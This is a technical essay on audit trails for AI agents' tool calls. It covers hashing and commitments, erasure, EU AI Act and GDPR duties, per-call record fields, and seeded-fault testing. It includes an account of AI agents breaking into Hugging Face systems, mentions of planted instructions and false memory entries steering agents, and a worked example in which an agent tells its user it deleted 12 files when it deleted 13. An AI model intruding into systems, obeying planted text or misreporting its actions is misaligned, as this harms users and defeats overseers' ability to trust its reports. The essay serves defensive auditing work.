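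Metere's test made no mistakes in 27,000 simulated runs, but Metere had injected exactly the types of failure that the definition covers, so this mainly shows that the program implements the definition correctly. In another experiment, ten families of language models generated harmful and harmless requests. The runtime, which also scanned for leaked data, caught 76.3% of the harmful ones with no false alarms. Metere attributes the misses to requests that contained no recognisable fault and reports perfect detection for the rest. That explanation leaves out harmful requests whose faults the system isn't designed to detect.

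### Partial logs in the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face says it analysed "the full attacker action log", with more than 17,000 events, to reconstruct a timeline, identify the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. At the time, the company didn't know which model was behind the attack and was still assessing whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data.

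Hugging Face made a narrower claim in a later technical timeline. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover", dated from 9 to 13 July, according to the passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Investigators recovered these actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox it had used, linked them to shell commands, and compared them with logs from Hugging Face's own systems. They deciphered most, but not all, of the encrypted material.

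This reconciled a record from the intruder's side with one from the victim's. Actions that appear in both are well supported, but the total number of actions can't be inferred from the number recovered. Kuan, who has a commercial interest in better logs, told Help Net Security that investigators could retrieve only some of the agent's logs.

The comparison was also probably weaker for the early part of the attack. The recovered actions span about four and a half days, but skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face as saying the agent spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. Before that, the agent moved through other organisations' systems, where Hugging Face's logs could confirm little. Such a gap can matter even if every later record survives. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) shows that when the record of one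 handoff in a chain is missing, an auditor can't trace any later step back to the start.

Accounts from other parties filled some of the gaps. Breached.company (2026) lists accounts from OpenAI, which operated the agents; the software company JFrog; and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which investigated on site without payment. According to Breached.company, these accounts agree with Hugging Face's on the forensic evidence. They also replaced the early picture from July, when investigators could reconstruct only a single agent's activity over one weekend.

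Findings that something didn't happen need the most caution. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs doesn't mean no data left the systems. Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, but said it had verified that its published software packages were clean. If the company checked the packages themselves, that finding doesn't depend on whether the logs were complete.

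## How much of each call should be kept?

Hugging Face's investigators could follow the intruder because they could read most of the records they recovered. With only hashes of the agent's commands, they could have counted the actions and tested guesses about them, but not read what the agent tried to do. However, readable records of an agent's actions on Ana's laptop would soon contain passwords, private letters and other people's data.

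### What an investigator needs to read

Security teams have good reasons to keep everything. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a guide for heads of corporate security, recommends recording users' prompts, the model's output and reasoning, the data it accessed and its tool calls. For call 41, that record would include Ana's request and any web page the model read beforehand. If the page contained planted instructions to delete `reports/old`, its text would probably be the best evidence that the idea didn't come from Ana.

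Full text also lets an auditor check what the agent told the user. Suppose the agent reads `notes.txt` and tells Ana that, according to her notes, the old reports can be deleted. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record for such claims that stores the claim's position in the agent's answer, the exact passage cited, the version of the source and a hash of the events up to the answer. A further hash ties these together so that nobody can attach genuine evidence to the wrong claim or run. The auditor then compares the cited passage word for word with the saved version of the notes.

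In a test, this check caught 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to swap parts between records. When the swap involved the claim itself, the full record caught 99% of attempts, while a system that stored the citation and the event log separately caught only 18%. Adding a shared run identifier to the separate system raised this to 23%. A call identifier alone is therefore weak protection against someone who deliberately mixes genuine records. All these results assume an honest recorder.

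An auditor also needs the text to judge its meaning. One program that Hu and colleagues tested accepts a claim if at least half its words appear in the cited passage. If Ana's notes read "Never delete the old reports", the claim "Delete the old reports" would pass. The program accepted all 16 claims in a test that targeted this weakness. A more careful program still accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims in another test, so a person should read the passage when much depends on it.

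### What a full log would collect

Much of what a client-executed tool returns is irrelevant to the audit. A configuration file may contain a password, and a screenshot may show a colleague's messages. A full log gathers all this in one place, where a thief, or an agent with a shell tool, might find it. The log can also defeat the purpose of a call. If Ana wanted the 12 reports deleted because they listed employees' salaries, a log of their contents would be another copy.

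Zhu and Wang argue that a complete transcript is "neither necessary nor always safe". For each decision, their gate records categories, reason codes, identifiers and digests, but not documents, messages or customer records. They also consider attackers who try to get hostile text into the audit log, where it could mislead a language model that reviews the log later.

Their approach still requires someone to keep the content, because an auditor can repeat the gate's decision only while the facts behind the digests are available. The record can also leak private data through its short free-text summaries. The program rejects a field labelled as raw content and checks for one fixed test marker, but it would not detect a password in a summary.

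### Four ways to keep a call

A developer can keep less than a full log but more than a minimal one by redacting sensitive content before writing the record. A digest-only log keeps facts such as the tool's name and the time readable but replaces the arguments and results with hashes. The developer can also combine a digest-only log with a separate store of encrypted content. The table assumes that the raw log includes everything the model read.

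| Audit question | Raw content | Redacted content | Digests only | Digests, with encrypted content stored apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the arguments change between approval and dispatch? | Answerable | Only for the parts that remain | Answerable | Answerable |
| Which folder did the call name? | Answerable | Answerable if the path remains | Only by testing suspected paths | Answerable with the key |
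| Did the model read a planted instruction? | Answerable | Answerable if the instruction remains | Only if someone else kept the text | Answerable with the key |
| Did the agent describe the tool's output correctly? | Answerable | Partly | Only if someone else kept the output | Answerable with the key |
| Is the file Ana produces later the one the agent read? | Answerable | Partly | Answerable | Answerable |

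Redaction can remove both too little and too much from the same call. Software that looks for card numbers may miss a password in an ordinary sentence and delete an account number that the auditor needed. The auditor also can't tell whether the missing text mattered.

Digests work well when both sides have kept a copy of a document and disagree about which is genuine, but they are much less useful if nobody kept one. Storing the content encrypted makes it possible to answer more questions later and limits who can read it, although someone has to manage the keys. Encrypted storage is probably worth the trouble for deletions, payments and messages, while digests may be enough for routine calls.

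### Guessing what a hash hides

A plain hash doesn't hide a short or predictable value. Suppose the agent enters a four-digit door code in a form, and the log stores the hash of that code. Anyone with the log can hash all 10,000 possible codes and look for a match. An ordinary laptop can compute a million hashes a second, so this takes at most a hundredth of a second. Trying every ten-digit phone number would take less than three hours.

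The hash function works as intended here, since reversing a hash is infeasible only when there are too many possible inputs to try. Hashing the whole form instead of the code doesn't help if the attacker already knows the other fields. File paths can also be easy to guess. An attacker who has a leaked document can hash it to check whether Ana's agent read the same document. Basu's receipts share this weakness because they contain a plain hash of the inputs, whereas Sello encrypts its hashes for the owner.

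The remedy is to add a secret random value before hashing:

*c* = *H*(*r*, *m*)

Here *m* is the door code and *r* is a random 256-bit number generated for this call. The log stores only *c*, which cryptographers call a commitment. An attacker without *r* would have to guess it along with the code, and *r* has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. In a dispute, Ana can reveal *r* and *m*, and the auditor can recompute *c*. Ana can't feasibly find a different code that gives the same *c*.

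The random value *r* is often called a salt, which can be misleading because password databases usually store the salt next to the hash. A salt prevents attackers from using a table of hashes prepared in advance, but attackers who have the salt can still try all 10,000 codes. For an audit log, *r* therefore has to be stored separately from the hash.

Commitments also make it harder to compare the arguments approved with those dispatched. If the client runtime chose a new *r* at dispatch, the two commitments would differ even if the arguments were the same. The runtime should therefore use one *r* for all records of a call and a new one for the next call. To find an earlier unresolved call with the same arguments, it can keep a separate keyed hash of them, such as an HMAC, with a key that only the runtime can read.

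### Erasing content from a chain

A hash chain seems to rule out erasure, since changing one record alters every later hash. With commitments, the developer can keep the content outside the chain:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*c*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

To erase the door code, the keeper deletes *m* and *r* from the private store. The chain still verifies because its hashes depend on *c*, which hasn't changed. Deleting only *m* would not be enough, because anyone who finds *r* can try the 10,000 codes again.

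For larger items such as screenshots, the runtime can encrypt the content and its *r* together, with a separate key for each item. Deleting the key then makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in old backups, as long as nobody kept a copy of the key. The chain should still hold a commitment to the original content, not just a hash of the encrypted file, because some common encryption methods let a dishonest keeper prepare one file that decrypts to two different texts under two keys.

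This method erases only the copies that depend on the deleted secret. The agent service still has the tool's result in its conversation history, and may have sent it to another company that runs the model. The readable parts of the chain also remain, including "approved by ana". If Ana's name may need to be erased later, the log should identify her by a random number, with the link to her name kept in the private store.

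Erasure can also destroy evidence that someone wants to hide. If the company deletes the key for call 41, the chain still verifies, but nobody can read what Ana saw before she approved the deletion. The log should therefore contain a new record for each erasure, with the date, the reason and the person responsible.

If Ana and the company each have a complete copy of the key, either can open the content, and it stays readable until both delete their copies. If each has only part of the key and decryption requires both parts, neither can read the content alone, but either can make it permanently unreadable by deleting its part. Complete copies are better for preserving evidence in their dispute, while a divided key gives Ana more privacy.

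### Who should hold the content

Keeping the content on Ana's laptop gives nobody else new access to her files. But she could delete whatever weakens her case, and the evidence could be lost if the laptop is stolen or breaks.

On a company laptop, the employer could keep the content of each call and investigate faults without relying on the employee. It could also use the same records to measure how fast people work or to read their private messages.

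The agent service already receives every result, and it can keep records after a laptop fails. However, one break-in there could expose many customers, and the company might want to train models on the stored files. In Ana's dispute, the company would also control evidence against itself. Archiving local evidence there would give the company data it doesn't normally receive, such as folder listings from before and after each call.

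The service can store the encrypted content while Ana keeps the keys. It could then lose or delete her data but not read it. Ana could still refuse to open the evidence, but the commitments in the chain would prevent her from replacing it with something more favourable.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's logging articles apply only to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, such as biometric identification or recruitment. It can also be high-risk because it is a product regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one.

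The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must record the times of each use, the database searched and the people who verified the result, but they need to include input data only when it led to a match. The article doesn't mention tool arguments, approvals or protection against tampering.

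Two other articles set minimum periods for keeping logs. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a law firm's copy of the text, requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, to keep logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use these systems. Both articles cover only logs under the company's control. For a client-executed call in a high-risk system, the agent service would have to keep its own logs, but normally not a log stored only on a customer's laptop. If the customer is a company using the system for its work, it would have to keep that log itself. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

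These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left the three articles unchanged but postponed them. The official text on EUR-Lex gives these dates:

| High-risk system | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | The date of a later significant design change, if there is one |
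| Systems intended for public authorities, even without a design change | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Many client-side agents are not high-risk systems, so these duties do not apply to them. An assistant that tidies folders or edits code normally fits neither annex. Under the Omnibus, software used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, automation or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. But intended use matters, so an agent designed to rank job applicants could be high-risk even if it runs on the same laptop and uses the same file tools.

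A service outside the high-risk category may still have to preserve records. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI, can order a company to retain any data needed to assess its compliance with the Act. This power covers many agents whose provider also develops the underlying model. The AI Office generally has five years to penalise an infringement. A company that deletes its logs after six months could erase relevant evidence long before that period ends, unless it is ordered to keep them first.

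### What data protection law requires

*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), can apply to an agent's logs whether or not the agent is high-risk. It requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and forbids later uses that are incompatible with those purposes. A company that stores Ana's files for audits can't assume it may also train a model on them.

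The GDPR also requires data minimisation. In the wording quoted by the Carter Center, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. For call 41, this is a reason to keep folder listings with hashes rather than copies of all 12 reports. The GDPR may still apply to hashed data, because someone may be able to link a hash to a person.

Time limits follow from the same principle. Thomas Helbing's *Storage Limitation (Article 5(1)(e) GDPR)* explains that an organisation must erase personal data once the data has served its purpose, without waiting for a request. People can also ask for erasure under Article 17 of the GDPR, for example when the data is no longer necessary. This right extends to people other than the user, so an employee whose salary appears in one of Ana's reports could ask the company to erase its copy.

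Article 17 has exceptions for data that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. If Ana demands compensation, the company can keep the evidence it needs for its defence. The exceptions do not justify keeping every customer's screenshots indefinitely in case one of them sues.

datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* describes the six-month minimum for high-risk systems as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules, but the Act allows other laws, particularly on data protection, to override it. The minimum doesn't apply to Ana's assistant, so the company has to justify its own retention period for each kind of data. The listing of `reports/old` may still be useful nine months later, when a tax inspector asks for a missing report, while a screenshot with a colleague's messages may be useless after a few days. With a separate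 key for each item, the company can erase the screenshot and keep the listing.

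## What the record of one call should contain

No retention period can bring back a fact that nobody recorded. An auditor who opens the record of call 41 may have to answer eight questions:

1. Who asked for something, and what did they ask for?
2. What did the model propose?
3. Which rules applied?
4. Who approved the call, and what exactly did they approve?
5. What ran, and where?
6. What changed?
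7. What did the client report, and what did the agent tell the user?
8. Who vouches for each of these facts?

The record needs to identify who vouches for each fact, because different parties observe different stages of the call. A single signature at the end can't show this.

### Fields, stage by stage

The fields in the table come from these questions. Each field's source is the party that observes the fact most directly, though the auditor may not trust that party.

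| Stage | Field | Purpose | Source | Question lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Case, session and call identifiers | Link all records of one call | Agent service | Which records belong together? |
| Request | The user and their request | Compare the action with what they wanted | Agent service | Who asked, and for what? |
| Request | Material the model had read | Look for planted instructions | Agent service | Where could the idea have come from? |
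| Proposal | Tool name and arguments, with a digest | Fix the proposal before anyone acts on it | Agent service | What did the model propose? |
| Proposal | Model and agent versions | Find similar faults in other calls | Agent service | Which model proposed it? |
| Validation | Full path or address | Identify one target | Client runtime | Which folder did the path mean? |
| Validation | Rules, their versions and the outcome | Repeat the decision later | Gate or client runtime | Which rules applied? |
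| Approval | Decision, including denials and expiries | Distinguish refusals from faults | Whoever decided | Did anyone refuse? |
| Approval | The person, rule or classifier that decided | Avoid mistaking a rule for consent | Whoever decided | Who approved it? |
| Approval | Text of the prompt and digest of the state | Establish what the approval covered | Client runtime, signed by the approver | What exactly did they approve? |
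| Approval | Expiry and number of uses | Detect late or repeated use | Gate or client runtime | Was the approval still valid? |
| Dispatch | "Started" record, written first | Identify calls that may have run | Client runtime | Could an unfinished call have changed something? |
| Dispatch | Machine, account, working directory and sandbox | Locate the execution site | Client runtime | Where did it run? |
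| Dispatch | Runtime and tool versions | Find the code that ran | Client runtime, or attestation | What ran? |
| Dispatch | Digests of the arguments and state | Compare the call with its approval | Client runtime | Did anything change in between? |
| Effect | State before and after, with the responsible process | Measure the change | System recorder or outside service | What changed, and what changed it? |
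| Effect | Outcome, including "partial" and "unknown" | Prevent unsafe retries | Client runtime, after a check | Did the call finish? |
| Result | Text returned, and what the agent told the user | Find false reports | Agent service | What did each of them report? |
| All | Author, signature, time, position and previous hash | Detect edits and assign responsibility | Each author | Who vouches for this? |

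The table has no field for the model's reasons. Wang and colleagues point out that information can influence a decision without justifying it. For example, a false memory entry can cause an agent to take an action that the entry doesn't justify. Listing what the model had read lets an auditor look for possible influences without accepting the model's own explanation.

Denied calls take little space to record, but developers can easily forget to log them. A log of only successful calls can't show that a gate ever blocked a call. *The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026) requires programs to record blocked, denied, failed and timed-out calls as well as successful ones.

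The approval and the execution also need separate records, so that recording the execution doesn't require editing the approval. Fenoglio, Gjoreski and colleagues (2026), in *WebAgents*, use this arrangement in a system that downloads signed agent programs and runs them with the user's own models and tools. A "Run Plan" fixes the program, model, permissions and tools before the run, and a "Run Record" describes what happened, so an auditor can compare the two.

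### A production system without a case identifier

The identifiers in the first row are easy to overlook because each program's own log looks complete without them. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes how overlooking them caused problems in a system that used AI agents to check the identity of consumer credit applicants. A US lender that turns someone down must give reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered.

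The tools' logs were adequate for debugging, but the entries had no case identifier. An auditor who started from one applicant's case couldn't reliably find the document retrievals and policy checks behind the decision. The team then required the identifier on every tool call and logged it with every response. After that, internal auditors could reconstruct the whole chain of calls from the identifier alone.

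The repair was laborious because no existing tool could accept or pass on a case identifier. The team had to change every tool's interface, then test and validate each tool again. Guda and colleagues conclude that developers have to design for audits before they build the tools and can't make them auditable later through better logging. They don't report how many tools were involved or what the work cost, and the operational data is confidential. The tools on a user's laptop may come from many different developers, so adding an identifier to all of them later would probably be even harder.

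The same deployment shows why the record should include the version of each rule applied. The compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but a person had not yet signed off on the new policy, and the agent kept applying the old one. Internal auditors noticed this after the system's monitoring had missed it. A log line that read "policy check passed" would not have shown which version the agent applied.

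Guda and colleagues also publish a procedure that writes one record before a tool runs and another afterwards. It numbers the records within each case so that gaps are visible. If the evidence for a case is incomplete, the case goes to a person and the automated decision isn't saved. They prove that the procedure identifies cases that comply with their rules, provided no call bypasses the gate and the records and rule data are sound. They describe bypasses as the dominant failure in practice.

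### The completed record of call 41

Suppose Ana approves deleting 12 files, her word processor saves a thirteenth, and the client runtime deletes all 13. With the fields above, the record might look like this. The name in brackets is each entry's signer, and the digests are invented and shortened. Each entry also contains the previous entry's hash, but the example omits these hashes.

```
CALL 41      case tidy-17      session 7c2e      6 October 2026

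88  REQUEST      14:01:52   [agent service]
      user             ana, signed in from laptop-ana
      request          "Tidy up my old reports"
      model had read   listing of /home/ana/reports

89  PROPOSAL     14:02:07   [agent service]
      versions         model M-4, agent 5.2
      tool             delete_folder
      arguments        path = reports/old            digest 6b1f

90  VALIDATION   14:02:07   [client runtime]
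      started from     /home/ana
      full path        /home/ana/reports/old         digest 9d20
      rule             deletion policy 7: ask the user

91  APPROVAL     14:02:15   [ana]
      decision         approved by a person after 8 seconds
      prompt           "Delete 12 files in /home/ana/reports/old?"
      covers           arguments 9d20, tool version 2.1
      state            a4c8, 12 files (list A)
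      limits           one use, before 14:12:15

92  STARTED      14:02:40   [client runtime]
      site             laptop-ana, account ana, no sandbox
      versions         client runtime 3.4, delete_folder 2.1
      arguments        9d20
      state            e71b, 13 files (list B)
      permission       record 91, first use

93  EFFECT       14:02:41   [system recorder]
      before           13 files
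      call 41 process  13 files removed, none refused
      after            folder absent

94  RESULT       14:02:41   [client runtime]
      outcome          succeeded
      returned text    "Deleted reports/old"

95  REPORT       14:02:46   [agent service]
      told the user    "I deleted the 12 old reports you approved."

OUTSIDE EVIDENCE
    14:02:49   [storage provider]   13 files removed from ana's copy
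    14:03:00   [witness]            95 records, latest hash 5e0a
```

The two lists contain file names and content hashes. The runtime stores both lists encrypted, outside the log.

1. **Check that nobody altered the record.** The signatures are valid, the hashes match, and the witness has the same count and latest hash. This doesn't yet show that the entries are true.
2. **Check the target.** Starting from `/home/ana`, the path `reports/old` leads to the folder in the prompt. The digest of the full path is 9d20 at validation, approval and dispatch.
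3. **Check the permission.** Ana's approval was still valid, covered the tool version that ran, and had not been used before.
4. **Compare the states.** Ana approved state a4c8, but the runtime started from state e71b. This is the discrepancy.
5. **Find the difference.** List B contains all 12 files from list A and one more, `tax-summary.docx`. The file's saved metadata shows that the word processor created it at 14:02:31, after Ana's approval.
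6. **Establish what removed the file.** The system recorder attributes all 13 deletions to call 41's process, so Ana didn't delete the new file by hand. The storage provider's count also supports 13 deletions, although it can't show what caused them.
7. **Compare the reports.** The runtime's message gives no count, and the agent told Ana about only 12 files.

The auditor can conclude that Ana approved 12 of the deletions but not the thirteenth. The record also suggests this happened because client runtime 3.4 recorded the second state but didn't compare it with the first. The auditor could search for that version to find other calls with the same fault. If the storage provider keeps deleted files for a while, Ana may be able to recover her tax summary.

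A log with only the tool, arguments, approval and outcome would have passed every check. Recording the state at both approval and dispatch helps the auditor even though the runtime failed to compare the two states in time.

The agent service, the laptop and the storage provider use different clocks, so the times require some caution. Msebenzi warns that a record's timestamp is only a claim by the record's author, and uses numbering and the hash chain to establish the order of events. The 25-second gap between approval and dispatch is more reliable than the gap between the deletion and the provider's entry, because the approval and dispatch times both come from the laptop's clock.

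### What current formats record

OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI software describe a tool execution as a span, a timed record of one operation. In late 2025, the span's fields included the tool's name, a call identifier and any error. Arguments and results were optional because they may be sensitive. General OpenTelemetry attributes can add the host and software version, but the tool conventions had no field for an approval. Programs usually export a span only after the operation ends, so a crash during the call could leave no span.

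Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can export events through OpenTelemetry. In late 2025, their documentation described one event for the decision about a tool call and another for its result. Both agents distinguished decisions made by a person from those made by a configured setting. Both products change often, so a company should compare the events from its installed version with the table of fields above.

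Msebenzi's `evidence.action` format, defined in an individual Internet-Draft that expires on 29 January 2027, is closer to an audit record. Each record is signed, is linked to the previous one, and contains a "request commitment", a hash of the facts that identify the action. For an ordinary tool call, these facts are the action type, the tool and a hash of the arguments. The commitment omits the outcome and timing so that a gate can compute the same value before the call runs. If the gate's value equals the recorder's, both handled the same request.

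A verifier returns one of three verdicts. VALID means every check passed. INVALID means the verifier found a key but the record failed against it, for example because the signature was wrong. UNVERIFIABLE means the verifier couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the key was unavailable or the chain was broken. The draft forbids merging INVALID and UNVERIFIABLE because an unavailable key calls for a different response from a failed signature.

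For call 41, the verdict would be VALID. The record would correctly show that a user allowed the call and that it ran to completion, but it would have no field for the number of files Ana approved. The draft has event types for reading and editing files but none for deleting them, so the call would be recorded as a general tool call, with its path hidden in a hash.

| Audit need | OpenTelemetry tool span, late 2025 | Claude Code and Codex events, late 2025 | `evidence.action` |
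|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Optional | Some or all, depending on the product and settings | A hash, or the full command for shell calls |
| Who approved | No field | A person or a setting | "User", "config" or "hook", but not which user |
| What the approval covered | No field | No state of the target | A hash of the request, but not the state |
| "Started" record | Usually none | No separate event | None |
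| Partial or unknown outcome | No separate value | No separate value | No separate value |
| Observed effect | No field | No independent check | Content hashes for file edits only |
| Protection against edits | None in the conventions | None in the exported events | Signatures and a hash chain |

All of them would therefore need at least the state at approval and at dispatch, a "started" record, the observed effect and an "unknown" outcome. The draft's "timed out" outcome doesn't replace "unknown", because a call that exceeds its time limit may or may not have changed something.

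Msebenzi also reports that the format has a field for a reference to the gate's authorisation, but no current program uses it to link to a separate authorisation. The recorder leaves the whole gate section empty. A companion gate fills it in, but the reference is only the record's own hash. An auditor who sees a value in this field shouldn't assume that a separate approval exists.

### Testing an audit trail with known faults

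A complete list of fields doesn't guarantee that programs will fill them in correctly or that anyone will compare them. A developer can test this by seeding faults. One person inserts known errors into test runs and keeps a list, and an auditor who hasn't seen the list tries to find the errors.

| Seeded fault | How to create it | What should reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped record | Delete a file, remove its records and rebuild the hash chain | The observed changes, or the witness's count and hash |
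| Changed arguments | Change the path after the approval | The argument digests at approval and dispatch |
| Replayed approval | Use one approval for a second deletion | The approval's number of uses |
| False result | Leave one file in place and report full success | The state after the call |
| Changed state | Add a file between approval and dispatch | The two state digests |
| Missing outcome | Cut the power after the last deletion | A "started" record with no outcome |
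| No fault | Run the call normally | Nothing; any alarm is false |

The dropped records should include the last one in the log. Msebenzi writes that the removal of any record is detectable from the records alone, but the draft's verification steps would accept a chain missing its final record. A closing checkpoint with the number of records would reveal the loss, but it is optional and someone could remove it too. The draft's published test set wouldn't expose this problem, because only one of its six examples is a tampered record, and it has a changed event, not a missing record.

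The developer should also run enough tests of each type. If the auditor finds all *n* faults of one type, the true miss rate *p* could still be as high as

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

at 95% confidence. With 20 faults this limit is about 14%, and with 100 it is about 3%. The formula assumes independent faults that resemble the ones that will occur in practice, so 100 copies of the same error don't count as 100 tests.

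Fenoglio and colleagues used a similar method to test whether WebAgents blocks forbidden actions. They created 716 violations from 61 templates, along with 295 harmless runs that followed the same paths. For each template, they specified in advance what must not happen and at which stage the system should refuse. A violation counted as blocked only if the system explicitly refused in time, so an accidental crash didn't count. WebAgents blocked all the violations and accepted all the harmless runs.

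They then repeated the tests with one type of check removed at a time.

| Check removed | Violations of the matching type | Still blocked | All 716 violations still blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package verification | 191 | 48.7% | 86.3% |
| Trust in the publisher | 14 | 14.3% | 98.3% |
| Authorisation | 34 | 47.1% | 97.5% |
| Compatibility | 85 | 76.5% | 97.2% |
| Second check of the plan before the run | 55 | 30.9% | 92.5% |
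| Control of model and tool calls | 80 | 30.0% | 92.2% |
| Validation of outputs | 196 | 17.9% | 77.5% |
| Resource limits | 61 | 18.0% | 93.0% |

The second row shows why developers should report each type of fault separately. Without the publisher check, WebAgents missed 12 of 14 violations of that type, but its overall rate was still 98.3% because the test set contained so few of them. Removing checks also shows which ones matter, which a perfect score alone doesn't. Every violation that was no longer blocked went through silently.

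These results measure whether the system prevented violations, not whether an auditor could find them in the log afterwards. The tests used simulated models and services and assumed that the runtime was trustworthy. Fenoglio and colleagues also fixed one flaw they found before the final run, so the perfect score describes the repaired system. In 12 of the 716 refusals, the system stopped the right action but gave a different reason code from the expected one, so an auditor who relied on the codes could have misunderstood why it refused.

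There is little other evidence on complete audit trails. In their survey, Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from an agent's sources and actions to its final claims.

### Valid records and supported claims

A seeded fault can damage the record itself or leave it intact but make its content misleading, and these two kinds of fault need separate scores. Record 95 is structurally valid because the agent did tell Ana that it had deleted 12 reports. Its content is still misleading, because record 93 shows that the agent's statement leaves out a file.

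Hu and colleagues use receipts to tie an agent's claims to their sources. They check whether a receipt is structurally valid separately from whether its evidence supports the claim. In one test, they altered each of 16 valid receipts in nine structural ways, such as changing a quotation, reordering events or removing evidence, and their program rejected all 144 altered receipts. Unsupported claims got through the word-matching check they use to judge support.

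In another test, Hu and colleagues ran 128 question-answering tasks in which the program used the title of the top search result as its answer. All 128 receipts passed the structural checks, and the cited text always contained the claim, but only 10 answers matched the correct one. The test wasn't meant to produce good answers, but it shows that receipts can pass these checks even when most of the answers they document are wrong.

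The receipts also let an auditor repeat the checks in two ways. In a bundle replay, a program reloads the saved record and verifies it again without running the agent. This typically took about 1.3 milliseconds per run. In an execution rerun, the agent repeats the task and the program compares the new sequence of events with the original, which took about 17 seconds. In a larger test with real models, both methods succeeded for at least 99.7% of runs with each type of receipt. The agents completed only 71% to 73% of their tasks, so a successful replay is little evidence of whether the agent completed its task.

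For a deletion or an email, only the bundle replay is safe on the user's own machine. The folder would already be gone if call 41 were rerun, and rerunning an email call would send a second copy. An auditor could rerun the deletion in a sandbox with a restored copy of the folder, but would also have to save the thirteenth file at the right moment to reproduce the fault.

Hu and colleagues' more careful support check also compares numbers, names and dates and looks for contradictions. On unfamiliar kinds of error, it accepted 9.4% of unsupported claims, compared with 34.9% for word matching and 12.5% for a language model used as a judge. It also rejected about 16% of the supported claims. Such a check could compare the "12" in record 95 with the "13" in record 93.

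An audit that confirms only that an output file exists can greatly overstate an agent's success. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that build and analyse computer models of structures such as beams and frames. When the agents had only general instructions for building the models, 87.0% of 1,350 runs produced the required model file, but 25.0% produced a model that matched the reference and 22.0% passed every check. With specialised instructions and validation, 82.9% passed every check.

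### Matching the record to the stakes

A full record for every call would make the important records harder for the user to notice, collect more private data from files than necessary, and add time spent waiting for outside parties to confirm something. Storage matters less, since 2,000 file reads would take up about 1 MB at 512 bytes per event, the figure Bindschaedler and colleagues measured for their recorder.

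| Kind of call | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Reading `notes.txt` | Identifiers, tool and versions, execution site, full path, a protected digest of the content, the rule that allowed the call, and the outcome |
| Reversible change | Renaming a file | The same, plus a "started" record, the state before and after, and how to undo the change |
| Irreversible local change | Deleting `reports/old` permanently | Every field in the table, with the approved state checked again at dispatch and the effect observed by another program |
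| Irreversible action outside the laptop | Sending an email or a payment | Every field that applies, plus the message or terms in encrypted form and, if possible, a receipt from the service |

Denied calls need a record at every level, even though they have no effect to measure. For a refused deletion, it is usually enough to record the proposal, the rule or person that refused it, and the reason.

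The client runtime or the gate should choose the level, not the model or the tool's own label. They should treat a script such as `tidy.sh` as irreversible if neither can determine what it will do. The level may also depend on earlier calls. Reading a file of passwords changes nothing on the laptop, but it becomes important if the agent then sends an email. The short record of the read lets an auditor trace the file's path and check whether the email contained the same content.

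The stakes also determine what should happen when recording fails. Msebenzi requires programs to report such a failure but lets each operator decide whether the agent may continue. For a read-only call, continuing and marking the gap in the log is usually reasonable. For an irreversible call, the runtime should wait until the approval and the "started" record are saved to disk. For example, if Ana's disk is full, the old reports can stay in place until she frees some space.
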